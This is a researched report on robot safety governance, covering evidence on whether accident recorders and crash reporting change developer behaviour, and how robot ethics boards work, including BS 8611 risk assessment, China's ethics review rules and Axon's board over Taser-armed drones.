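The University of Oxford expects work on the ethical black box to "improve the safety of robots overall", because manufacturers can learn from the errors it records. This requires developers to act on what they learn. A log can help developers who want to fix a fault and put pressure on those who would rather wait.

The claim to test is that developers design more safely, or repair faults sooner, when they know that others will read the record. Suppose a care robot's fall detector stops working for a minute every night, and the company's engineers could discover this from the robot's log. They may be more likely to fix it this week, rather than leave it for next year's model, if someone outside the company can read the same log and ask about any delay.

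There is decent evidence that recorders change how people drive, but much less that they change what developers do. In the best-documented cases involving developers, the effect of the record is hard to separate from the effects of lawsuits and regulators.

### Has any manufacturer fitted one?

No manufacturer appears to sell a robot with an ethical black box under that name. The nearest case is the Tribonix exoskeleton from the mock accident in Bristol. Winfield and colleagues developed its recorder for that trial with the company's help. The small manufacturer was willing to cooperate with researchers for a test, but this doesn't show that it would put a recorder in the suits it sells.

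Other researchers have built a similar black box for robots, which *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes as part of a system for monitoring robots and diagnosing faults. In the earlier robotics work that the paper reviews, each team generally logged data in its own way for its own problem and had little need to reuse the method elsewhere. The 2022 draft standard was meant to solve this problem.

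Some developers want far more data than the ethical black box would give them. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a lot can happen very fast during a run, and that supervising a robot is stressful and takes all of the operator's attention. The humanoid robot team therefore wants to log everything and study it later, including sensor recordings, ideally with no loss of detail, and the state of the robot's behaviour and control software over time. It also wants software that lets an engineer drag a slider through the run and see the robot's pose in 3D. The exoskeleton investigators, who struggled with columns of numbers, asked for much the same thing.

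For a team like this, an ethical black box would add little information during development. A standard recorder would matter more after the sale, when no engineer is watching the robot and somebody outside the company may want to see the log. Developers have good reason to record failures in the laboratory, but less reason to create evidence that a customer's lawyer could use against them.

In the published interviews with robot makers, nobody seems to have asked whether a recorder has changed a design. RoboTIPS says that Helena Webb, one of its researchers, did fieldwork with robotics professionals to find out what the recorder would need to do, but their answers would not show whether a company changed anything once it had one. In *From complexity to commercial readiness*, Moe and Greenberg interviewed industry roboticists about the difficulties of putting mobile robots among people, and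 researchers could run a similar study on logs and repairs.

A study of whether recorders change what developers do should examine what companies have done, because their opinions may be a poor guide. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports company interviews in which every respondent agreed that taking ethics into account was useful, but said their AI development practices did not do so. These interviews are old and concern ethics in general, but a robot maker could just as easily praise recorders and never fit one. The researchers also concluded that regulations force developers to consider ethical issues, which suggests that voluntary adoption will be slow.

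### Recorders and drivers

Fleet operators have used recorders long enough for researchers to measure their effect on drivers. *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* compared fleets that had recorders with similar fleets that did not. The 840 vehicles studied, 270 of them with a recorder, had 1,836 accidents in about 3,100 vehicle-years, or roughly 0.6 accidents per vehicle each year. The researchers estimated that recorders reduced accidents by about 20%, which would mean about 12 fewer accidents a year for a fleet of 100 vehicles with that accident rate.

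The estimate is imprecise, and the effect varied with the type of transport and the fleet's earlier safety record. The researchers matched the fleets instead of assigning recorders at random, so the companies with recorders may have been more careful in other ways. But the researchers had accident records for at least a year before and a year after installation, so the result is more believable than a simple comparison between fleets.

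Whether somebody uses the record also seems to matter. *Black box study shows a reduction in the number of accidents*, a summary of the same research, reports statistically significant reductions in accidents in several fleets where drivers could be confronted with their own behaviour.

A trial funded by the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration gives clearer evidence on this point. Drivers made their normal deliveries for 17 weeks in vehicles with a video recorder. For the first four weeks, the device recorded safety-related events, such as hard braking, but its feedback light was off and managers could not see the recordings. Managers then began using the recordings to coach drivers, and the number of events per mile fell at both carriers, by 52% at one of them. The recorder had been running from the start, so its presence alone doesn't explain the drop. Other changes during the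 17 weeks, such as in the weather, might explain part of it.

These results do not transfer easily to developers. A driver who brakes too late can brake earlier the next day, but a developer has to find the fault, change the software, test it and send it to every robot. The person who wrote the code may also never meet anyone it hurt. A fleet manager can coach or dismiss a driver, whereas the user of a care robot has no such power over its manufacturer. A regulator or a large customer, such as a chain of care homes, would have power closer to a fleet manager's.

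The fleet studies also suggest how future evidence on robots could be misread. If accidents fell after a care home got robots with recorders, this might be because staff had become more careful about where they parked the robots and when they charged them, without any change in the robots' design.

### The Uber death

Self-driving and partly automated cars are a better place to look for an effect on developers, because they keep records and outsiders investigate some of their crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, who later died. The car had failed to identify the pedestrian, according to Webb and colleagues. It takes data from the car to establish such a failure, because a bystander could have seen only that the car didn't stop.

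The death also angered many people. Webb and colleagues report that people in Arizona responded by attacking self-driving cars being tested in Phoenix. A developer testing there had a strong reason to be more careful, even if it never expected anyone to read its logs. If it changed its cars afterwards, the change alone would not show whether the record or the anger was the cause.

### Tesla and the missing data

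In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the record mattered mainly as evidence in a lawsuit. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph, then hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, Electrek reports. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

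Tesla told the plaintiffs that the crash data they wanted did not exist, but a forensic expert they hired recovered it. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*, Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly believed the data wasn't there. Its lawyers also argued that the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day.

In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, made up of $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Two months later the judge sanctioned Tesla over the missing data for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict because the trial evidence supported it and Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance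 Journal (2026) reports. Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026.

The record's effect on Tesla's cars is much harder to determine. Value the Markets notes that the company had vastly improved its technology between the crash and the verdict, so the verdict can't have caused those improvements. The crash data could have contributed if engineers had studied it, but they can hardly have done so if Tesla honestly believed that the data didn't exist.

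The damages may still affect future designs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists a brief that the Chamber, a business lobby, filed with other groups in July. In it, the groups urge the appeal court to reject an expansion of liability that would oblige manufacturers to adopt "non-standard automotive features". If the verdict has that effect, companies will have a financial reason to add safety features whether or not their cars have good recorders. The recovered data would have contributed to this change, but the main cause would be fear of damages.

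The same fear could also lead companies to record less data and delete it sooner. The sanction discourages them from withholding data they already have, but it does nothing to make them collect more.

### Ford and the crashes it didn't know about

A company can also collect a lot of data without learning that someone has died. Ford's BlueCruise is a "Level 2" system, which can steer, accelerate and brake but requires the driver to keep paying attention. In separate crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, a Ford with BlueCruise hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. NTSB (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, found no record that the driver or the system braked or steered in the last moments before either crash.

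Ford was already collecting data remotely to evaluate BlueCruise, but the NTSB found that the data did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. According to Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, Ford therefore learned of the San Antonio death two weeks later from a social media post, and of the fatal crash in Philadelphia a month later, when investigators contacted the company.

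A crash can't lead a developer to repair a fault sooner unless the developer hears about it. Besides storing data, a robot's recording system therefore needs a way to tell the company, and preferably somebody else too, when an event is worth looking at. A care robot could send a short message after any collision without sending pictures from the bedroom.

The NTSB recommended that Ford change BlueCruise to reduce excessive speeding and monitor drivers better, but it can't order the changes. A Ford spokesperson told WardsAuto that the company appreciated the investigation, which had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That response is accurate but incomplete, and it shows how a company can treat an unfavourable report as if it had cleared the product.

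Even if later Fords brake for stationary cars at night, the investigation may not be the reason. The NTSB thought both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle at the time, and noted that a recent federal safety standard covers such situations. Manufacturers would have to meet that standard even if nobody had read the data from these two crashes.

### Reporting crashes to a regulator

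Since 2021, the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 driver-assistance systems or systems meant to do all the driving. This comes close to the condition in the claim, because the companies know that an outsider will read at least a summary of what their cars did.

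Under the version in force since June 2025, a company must report a serious crash within five days of learning about it. A crash counts as serious if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. For systems that do all the driving, a crash also counts if a vehicle has to be towed away, and companies must report many lesser crashes monthly. The earlier version allowed only one day for some of the most serious crashes.

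Reporting costs are modest. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that about 110 companies will submit 9,574 reports a year, each taking two hours and roughly $250 of staff time. A similar duty for care robots would probably be affordable, although it would burden a small robot company more than it does Ford. It might also be popular, since 89% of US adults in a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey wanted self-driving car companies to be required to report collisions and other dangerous incidents.

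NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate, and it can make a company remedy a defect or take unsafe vehicles off the road. It says most companies contact it directly as soon as they learn of a particularly noteworthy crash, without waiting to file the report. This is some evidence that companies act differently when an outsider reads their reports, but only about how quickly they disclose crashes, not how they design cars. It is also the regulator's own impression, and a company that must report within days anyway loses little by calling early.

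### When it pays not to know

The order has a serious flaw as an incentive to record, because a company has to report a crash only after it receives notice of it. NHTSA acknowledges that a manufacturer with advanced recording and remote data may report more crashes than one without them because it learns of more. Better recording can therefore make a company look more dangerous, which gives a manufacturer that cares only about its public figures a reason to learn of as few crashes as possible.

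Consumer Reports wants the order to require any company technically able to receive data from its cars to identify and report crashes. This would cover a company that collects data for its own purposes but doesn't look for accidents. It would also give manufacturers a reason to build cars that can't send such data. The NTSB has a better remedy, requiring every new car with a Level 2 system to notify its manufacturer of reportable crashes, so that no company could avoid the duty by leaving out the equipment.

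In May 2026, after receiving 14 comments, NHTSA left the order unchanged. It said that it had struck the right balance between getting enough information for safety and limiting the burden on companies, and that most of the proposed changes went beyond what it intended for the renewal.

A reporting scheme for robots could copy the order's deadlines and avoid this flaw by requiring care robots to notify their manufacturer automatically of collisions. The regulator would also need to know how many robots each company had in use, or the company with the most robots would tend to look the worst.

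### Did the reports make cars safer?

The public crash figures can't show whether recorders change what developers do. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive, so nobody can work out a crash rate from the reports alone. A company whose crashes doubled might have become safer if its cars drove four times as far.

The 2025 changes also mean that newer crash counts can't be compared directly with older ones. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* reports that companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the car needed towing. Some minor crashes involving fully automated systems no longer have to be reported either. The number of reports could therefore fall after June 2025 even if the cars have not improved.

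To find out whether a software repair worked, a researcher would want to compare crashes before and after the update. But a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of its automated system, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Consumer Reports objects mainly to secrecy about the descriptions. The version matters at least as much for evaluating repairs, because without it nobody outside the company and NHTSA can connect a change in the software with a change in the crashes.

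Recalls would be better evidence than crash counts, because a recall is a company's response to a fault in its own design. A study could trace each recall back to the first report of the fault and measure how long the company took to act. Even then, a recall after a crash report might result more from NHTSA's powers than from the recorder. A developer that ignores its own log risks another accident, but the regulator can also take it to court if it doesn't respond.

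### Separating the reader from the record

An experiment could separate these effects more cleanly, and it would be better to randomise the faults rather than the robots. Giving outsiders access to the logs of half a company's robots would not work, because the developer would normally send a software repair to all of them.

Suppose several robot makers agree to share their logs with an independent reader, who describes every fault to its maker in the same technical detail. For a random half of the faults, the reader also says that it will ask in 90 days what the company has done. Since the reports are otherwise the same, any difference in repairs would come from the expectation that somebody will check. If this raised the share of faults repaired within 90 days from 40% to 60%, about 200 faults would give a good chance of detecting the difference. Faults that could injure someone soon would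 have to be excluded, because the company should fix those immediately.

The companies that volunteered would probably be more conscientious than average, and some might hurry to repair every fault once they knew an outsider had seen it. Both tendencies would make the measured difference smaller than the effect recorders would have on a reluctant developer.

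## What a robot ethics board is and what powers it can have

A board that reviews robots before they go on sale could catch some faults that a recorder would reveal only later. But some bodies called "ethics boards" or "ethics committees" can forbid a project, while others can only give advice.

### Four bodies with similar names

A research ethics committee belongs to a university, hospital or company that carries out studies. A company's ethics board advises on the company's products or, more rarely, rules on them. A public body that uses robots, such as a police force, may have its own board to advise on which robots to buy and how staff may use them. A national advisory council normally advises ministers or a parliament on policy rather than on individual products.

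Details vary, but the typical arrangements are these:

| | Research ethics committee | Company ethics board | Public user's board | National council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The institution doing the research | The company's directors, or a committee they set up | The public body or the authority above it | The government or parliament |
| When does it act? | Before a study and at intervals during it | When the company asks, or before each release if its charter requires this | Before a purchase or a new use | When a policy question comes up |
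| What may it see? | The full study plan and consent forms | Whatever the company shares, unless a contract gives it more | The user's plans, and the maker's data if the purchase contract allows | Mostly public evidence |
| Can it stop a project? | Yes | Only if a contract makes its decisions binding | Usually not, though it can advise against a purchase | No |
| Does it publish? | Depends on local rules | Depends on its charter | Depends on its terms | Usually |

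A board's subject can give the wrong impression of who controls it. Axon, a police equipment maker, set up its own board on policing technology, so that board belongs in the second column. A British example of the fourth type is still only a proposal. Winfield and Jirotka favour Geoff Mulgan's idea of a "machine intelligence commission", which would lead public debates, identify risks and make recommendations to Parliament.

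### Why approval of a study does not cover the product

Suppose a university committee approves a six-week trial of a care robot with 20 older people. Each volunteer signs a consent form, can leave at any time and has a researcher to call. The committee weighs the risk to these 20 people against what researchers might learn from the study. It does not decide whether a company should sell the robot to 5,000 people whom no researcher will visit.

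A small trial is also likely to miss rare faults. If the robot's fall detector fails once in every 10,000 days of use, the trial's 840 robot-days have only about an 8% chance of revealing it. With 5,000 robots in homes, the same fault would occur every two days on average.

The robot may also change after the trial. Winfield and Jirotka point out that the usual verification methods assume a system will never change its behaviour, so their results may no longer hold once the system learns. An update from the manufacturer causes the same problem. If the committee approved a study of version 1.0 and the company now sells version 1.4, the committee has not considered the version people are buying.

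A company may have trouble finding anyone else to review the product. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of what communities want from robots that support wellbeing, notes that auditing services are still more limited for robots than for other AI, and that regulation has a gap for robots in private homes. Its participants wanted extensive testing on a diverse range of people. A product board could insist on this, but it would need to review every significant update as well as the first model.

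### Ethical risk assessment under BS 8611

Such a board would naturally examine an ethical risk assessment. The British Standards Institution's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), better known as BS 8611, gives guidance on how to do one. It defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an ethical hazard as a possible source of such harm. The ethical risk is the probability of harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

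A design team lists the hazards, judges how likely and how serious the harm would be, and then decides how to reduce it. The 2016 edition of the standard lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, addiction and loss of employment. The standard also suggests ways to reduce each risk and to check that the measures work.

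A new edition replaced this edition on 27 March 2023. BSI (2023) updated the standard's first table and two of its clauses to help users identify ethical risks after new types of robot had appeared. The standard covers a robot's whole lifecycle, which suits a product that changes after the sale. But it is voluntary, like IEEE 7001, and a copy costs £232, which may deter a family from checking a company's assessment against it.

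### A robot teddy bear

In his blog post *RoboTED*, Winfield (2020) calls ethical risk assessment one of the most powerful tools available to a responsible roboticist. He is not neutral, since he helped draft BS 8611. In the paper behind the post, *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) try the method on an invented robot teddy bear.

RoboTed recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories and sings. It has cameras for eyes, and motors in its limbs let it shuffle and crawl. It sends the child's speech over the internet to a chatbot. It can also act as a child minder, letting parents watch, listen and speak through the bear remotely.

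Winfield and Winkle list 13 hazards, each with a risk level and a way to reduce the risk. They do not say how to check each measure, so the last column of the table below lists checks a board could ask for.

| Hazard | Level | Measure | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | A "RoboTed needs to sleep now" function | Compare playing time in homes with and without the function |
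| The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | The chatbot avoids language that suggests feelings | Search transcripts of trial conversations for such language |
| The child can't tell when her parents are listening | High | A notification, and the parents' own voices instead of the bear's | Ask children during a trial who can hear them |
| Parents rely too much on the child minder | High | Remove the function | Confirm that the bear on sale has no remote access |
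| Hackers take control of the bear | High | Strong encryption and password protection | Pay outside specialists to try to break in |
| Nobody can investigate an accident because there is no data log | High | An ethical black box inside the bear | Stage an accident and see whether an investigator can explain it |

The measures can conflict. A bear that "needs to sleep" sounds like a living creature, so the remedy for addiction makes the deception worse. A board could ask for "playtime is over" instead, which limits playing time without suggesting that the bear has needs.

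Members could reasonably disagree about the child minder function. Winfield and Winkle think the risk of over-reliance is too great and the function should be removed. A member with young children might reply that parents already use baby monitors, and would put a camera in the room if the robot lacked the function. But a child might tell the robot secrets that she wouldn't tell a baby monitor, so removing the function seems right, although the parent has the better argument when the baby is too young to talk.

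Board members could also disagree about deception. One might say that children have always pretended their teddy bears love them. Another might answer that, unlike an ordinary bear, the robot one turns its face towards the child and uses her name, which suggests affection even if its chatbot never says "I like you". No standard can settle how much pretence is acceptable, so the board would probably have to vote.

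The risk levels need more scrutiny than the measures. For physical hazards, Winfield and Winkle rate only the likelihood of harm, so they give the same medium rating to someone tripping over the bear and to a battery that overheats and may catch fire. A fire in a child's bedroom is far worse than a fall, so a board should ask for separate ratings of likelihood and severity.

Winfield and Winkle admit that the method is subjective and cannot reveal every risk. Hazards such as over-trust have no agreed measures, and some risks may differ between cultures. They therefore want design teams to involve a wide range of users, consult psychologists or social scientists, and repeat the assessment throughout the product's life. Because they invented the bear and assessed it themselves, their example illustrates the method but doesn't show how reliable it is. Giving the same specification to several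 teams and comparing their ratings would test its reliability with little effort.

### The five pillars and what companies should publish

In 2018, Winfield and Jirotka proposed five "pillars" for companies that claim to govern themselves ethically:

1. Publish an ethical code of conduct, and give employees a way to raise concerns without fear.
2. Train everyone in ethics and responsible innovation.
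3. Involve the wider public in innovation, assess the ethical risks of every new product and act on the findings.
4. Be open about how the company does all this.
5. Really value ethical governance.

As part of being open, a company must publish its ethics board's membership and terms of reference. Outsiders can then check the members for conflicts of interest and see whether the board can delay a product or only comment on it.

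Neither document shows whether the company follows the board's advice. A more useful annual report would also include the number of products the board reviewed, its recommendations and which of them the company rejected. Winfield and Jirotka come close to this when they ask for case studies of risk assessments, but a company can choose its most flattering cases.

They concede that sincerity, the fifth pillar, is hard to prove. Before publishing an earlier version of the list in February 2018, Winfield asked on Twitter which companies did ethical governance well. He received quite a few nominations but had not yet looked into them all when he published the list.

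### Designing a board

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, sets out five choices for a company that wants an ethics board. The paper is about developers of advanced AI, but most of its advice also applies to robot makers.

A board can advise the directors, oversee releases, help with risk assessments, review the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles or receive reports from whistleblowers. Overseeing releases seems the most valuable for a robot maker, because a fault is much easier to fix before the robots are in people's homes. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may become less thorough if they expect the board to find any problems.

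An internal ethics board consists of employees, who know the company well and can get information easily. But managers can disband the board, and members may hesitate to criticise a product their colleagues want to sell. An external board is a separate body with a contract. It is more independent but may take longer to learn what is happening inside the company.

Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at have 10 to 20 members. The researchers recommend a diverse membership with technical, ethical and legal expertise, and they think a company should not be able to remove members for their decisions. A board for care robots would also need someone who has worked in care.

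Small procedural rules can make a board powerless. If a board of 12 needs 10 members present, three absences prevent any decision. If only the company can call a meeting, the board can't respond to an accident that the company would rather not discuss.

An external board's decisions can be binding if the contract says so. Even then, the board can't physically stop a sale, and a company that ignores its decision faces at most legal liability for breaking the contract. The company may keep the right to overrule the board, for example if the company's directors reach the same voting majority. A board without binding powers can still publish its objections, and its members can resign in protest. Schuett and colleagues knew of only one company ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which makes decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

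A board needs money, information and sometimes outside experts. Meta funds its board several years in advance through a trust, so that the company can't threaten to cut the money after an unwelcome decision. The board's budget is $20 million a year, which no small robot company could afford. But an external board could serve several companies and share what it learned from one product when it reviewed the next.

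For care robots, a sensible minimum would be an external board that can delay a release until the company has answered its questions in writing. A veto would protect users better, but Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose binding powers. A power to delay might have much of the same effect if the board also published its reasons, because few companies would want to sell a care robot while their board's objections to it were public.

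### Compulsory review in China

China requires ethics review by law for a wide range of research and development. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) took effect on 1 December 2023. Organisations, including companies, that work in fields such as medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas.

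A committee has at least seven members, including experts in the technology, people with a background in ethics or law, and members from other organisations. At least five must attend a review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must support a decision. The committee normally decides within 30 days. It can approve a project, ask for changes or refuse, and it can later suspend or end work it has approved. Going beyond the approved scope can lead to penalties.

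Seven kinds of research also need a second review by outside experts convened by a government department. One is the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

In 2026, ten Chinese government bodies added rules specifically for AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, they adopted the rules on 20 March and published them on 3 April, with immediate effect. The industry ministry (MIIT) explains in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) that the 2023 rules remain the general basis and that penalties come from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data.

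Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* says that every company developing AI must have an ethics committee. The unofficial translation it includes is narrower, because it refers back to the 2023 rule about sensitive research. An organisation without a suitable committee can have an outside service centre review its work.

The AI rules don't mention robots, so whether they cover a robot depends on what it does. A care robot that decides for itself how to move around a frail person probably needs both reviews, since the list of systems that need expert review includes highly autonomous systems in risky situations. A powered exoskeleton might count as a "human–machine integration" system. Such systems are also on the list if they significantly affect health, behaviour or emotions. RoboTed could affect a child's emotions, but a child and a teddy bear probably don't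 form an integrated system.

The rules also don't specify whether selling a robot or updating its software requires a new application. They apply to AI research, development and "other activities", and applicants must describe the products they expect to create and who will use them, so a committee can consider the later product, unlike one that looks only at the volunteers in a trial. The committee must normally review approved work again within 12 months, or within six for projects on the expert list.

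There is little practical experience to judge the AI rules by. In May 2026, China's industry ministry began a pilot programme in selected provinces that includes helping organisations to set up committees and build service centres, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### Objections to ethics boards

A board may become too close to the company it is supposed to judge. The company pays it, supplies most of its information and may decide who serves another term. Schuett and colleagues note that a company can also hide an important fact from the board in a long document. Advance funding, members who choose their own successors and a right to question employees directly would reduce these problems but not remove them, since members may still come to like the people whose work they review.

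Critics also suspect that companies set up boards mainly to look responsible. Winfield and Jirotka likewise warn against using ethical governance as a "smokescreen" for the pursuit of profit. Publishing the board's recommendations makes pretence harder. Outsiders can then see whether the company ever changed a product in response, and they should not be reassured by a board that has approved every product without conditions.

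Lack of expertise is a problem with learned controllers, which even their developers don't fully understand. Lawyers and philosophers on a board may not notice that a company tested its robot only in bright rooms. The board can hire specialists, but Schuett and colleagues point out that the company could commission the same audit itself. The board's check still has some value because the board isn't trying to sell the robot. Engineers have gaps in their knowledge too. Someone who had worked in a care home might have asked how the staff would disinfect Rose's care robot.

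A 30-day review is also a long wait if an update stops a robot from bumping into people. China's rules allow two members to approve minor changes and set a 72-hour target for emergency reviews. A product board could go further by letting companies release urgent safety fixes immediately and reviewing the fixes afterwards. Companies would have to show that each of these updates was urgent, so that they couldn't use the exception for routine ones.

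The hardest objection to answer is that nobody elected the board. A dozen appointed people could prevent thousands of parents from buying a robot bear with a child-minding function, even if the parents understand the risks. One reply is that nobody elected the company's managers either, and they would otherwise make the decision alone. That reply works for a private company that has agreed to a board. It is much weaker for a police force, because elected officials should decide which robots the police may use, and the board should only advise them.

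Compulsory review does not remove this problem, because whoever writes the rules decides what counts as ethical. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* is a translation of the earlier draft of China's AI rules. According to the accompanying summary, the committees must confirm that the technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

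### What a board could do with recorder data

An ethics board could use data from a robot's recorder to check the predictions in a risk assessment. Suppose a board approved RoboTed because the company expected children to play with it for less than an hour a day. After six months, the board could ask for the distribution of daily playing times. If one child in 20 was playing for more than three hours a day, the board could ask the company to change the limit on playing time before the next version went on sale.

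For a care robot, the board might ask how often the fall detector stopped working, how many collisions there were and which software version each robot was running. Many of these events would be near misses that nobody reported. The board would need only totals, not pictures from people's bedrooms, and could ask for more detail if a number looked wrong.

The recorder Winfield and Winkle describe for RoboTed could not supply such totals, because it would store data only inside the bear and keep just the last few hours. That is good for privacy, but a few hours of data can't reveal an addiction. The bear could keep daily totals of playing time for a year, which would take up almost no space, and families could choose whether to share them.

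The existing proposals nearly link the board's work to the recorder. After assessing a robot teddy bear, Winfield and Winkle recommend that it have a recorder. Winfield and Jirotka's 2018 plan allows for both a board and a recorder, but they intend the recorder's data for accident investigators. Under China's AI rules, committees must check that a project keeps adequate logs and review the project again later. A committee could ask to see the logs during the later review, although the rules don't explicitly require this.

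A board that reads the logs should not also investigate serious accidents. If it had approved the robot, it would have a reason to blame the user or the cleaner rather than a design fault it had missed. Independent investigators should get the data directly and be free to criticise the board's original decision.

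## Whether ethics boards change what developers do

The best-documented ethics board in robotics belonged to Axon, a US company that makes Taser stun guns, police body cameras and drones. The board could advise Axon but not overrule it. In 2019 Axon took the board's advice on face recognition. In 2022 the board voted against a trial of Taser-armed drones, but less than three weeks later Axon announced that it would develop them anyway. Most of the board resigned, and Axon paused the project.

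Axon's ethics board had some influence, but it is hard to say how much. Axon was also under pressure from campaigners and the press, and we can't know what it would have done without the board. In the few studies of ethics reviews elsewhere, researchers mostly asked people whether a review had affected them and did not check what they built.

### Face recognition in 2019

Outside pressure on Axon began before the board had given any public advice. In April 2018 the US digital-rights group EFF and 41 other civil rights and civil liberties groups wrote to the new board, urging it to hold Axon accountable to the communities its products affect. The groups were already worried about face recognition.

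The Axon AI Ethics Board published its first report on 27 June 2019, after a year of meetings and research. The board concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough for body cameras, and was especially concerned that the technology worked less well for some races and genders than for others. It asked Axon not to develop face-matching products, either for its cameras or for the online system in which police store their evidence. Axon agreed the same day to keep the technology off its products, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). The Policing Project is a group at New York University's law school whose founder, Barry Friedman, later chaired the board.

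Axon promised less than the board had asked for. Rick Smith, its founder and chief executive, said the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time" and that its engineers would keep studying it. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, says that Axon continued laboratory research throughout the pause.

The board has a fair claim to credit for the pause. Smith said in 2019 that the decision was consistent with the board's recommendation, and he later wrote that police agencies had wanted the technology, so Axon was probably turning down sales. But he also gave technical limitations as a reason in 2019, and his 2025 account of the pause doesn't mention the board.

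Other companies held back too. According to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado, a backlash from civil liberties advocates and a wider debate about racial injustice helped push Axon and large technology companies to pause sales of face recognition to police. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor in body cameras, says it could use the technology to pick people out proactively but has chosen not to. Axon's board did not advise Motorola. Axon might therefore have waited even without a board, but it might not have made a public promise, which is harder to drop quietly.

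In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members also credit the board with getting Axon to withdraw a new software tool for collecting data from social media, support legislation on licence-plate readers and set up a group of community advisers. The tool's withdrawal may be better evidence of the board's influence than the face recognition pause, because it attracted much less publicity. But this is the members' own account. They say Axon rejected their advice at other times but don't list those occasions, so readers cannot work out how often the company followed the board's advice.

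### The vote on a Taser-armed drone

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board that it planned a Taser module called ION, which police could attach to a drone or a ground robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the review that followed. The nine members who later resigned wrote the report with Policing Project staff. It gives their side of the dispute but also explains why four members voted the other way.

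The board spent more than a year on the proposal. It chose to consider only the use it found most persuasive, which was to replace a gun when an armed person made it too dangerous for an officer to come close. An ordinary Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing someone with a weapon often use firearms instead. The board then designed a trial with the strictest safeguards it could think of, including these:

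- A person would decide on every shot, and the drone could never fire autonomously.
- The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that the rules allowed its use.
- The drone would record video of each incident from start to finish, and the public would later be able to see the footage.
- Elected lawmakers would have to authorise a police force to use it.
- Axon would be able to disable the drone if a force misused it.

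The video and activity log that Axon itself had proposed would have given an investigator much of what an ethical black box is meant to provide.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial, even assuming Axon adopted every safeguard. The four in favour pointed out that US police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought a small, well-controlled trial was worth the risk. The eight agreed that the drone might save lives but did not trust the police to follow the rules. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and officers dismissed by one agency often find work at another.

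They also had some evidence that a less lethal weapon can lead police to use more force. A review that Axon had paid for found only three studies that tried to measure whether Tasers change how often police use force. In Chicago, the overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, with no matching fall in their use of guns. The use of force decreased after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found 23% more use of force on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, but it had not assigned the Tasers at random. The third study, in Las Vegas, found that officers used Tasers in place of stronger force, but only in a training exercise where they were in no danger.

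This was a hard test of a board's influence because the main objection concerned the customers. Axon could not have resolved it with a better lock or a more accurate drone. It could only either wait for policing to improve or give up the product. A board that reviews a care robot will more often ask for a change such as a backup connection, which a company can add without losing the sale.

### The announcement and the resignations

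On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was "officially beginning development" of a remotely operated, non-lethal drone to stop such shootings. Fortune (2022) describes a concept video in which the drone waits in a school ceiling inside a case like a smoke detector, and a trained pilot takes control after a teacher presses a panic button.

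The board had discussed schools only briefly and had proposed no safeguards for them. Axon told board members about the plan shortly before making it public. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman says he "begged" Smith not to announce it without consulting them, as the board's operating principles required.

Members also doubted that the idea would work. As Friedman and colleagues point out, people who carry out mass shootings often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser's probes, and it was unclear how a drone would get through closed doors. Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors. Both problems would probably have come up in a review before the announcement.

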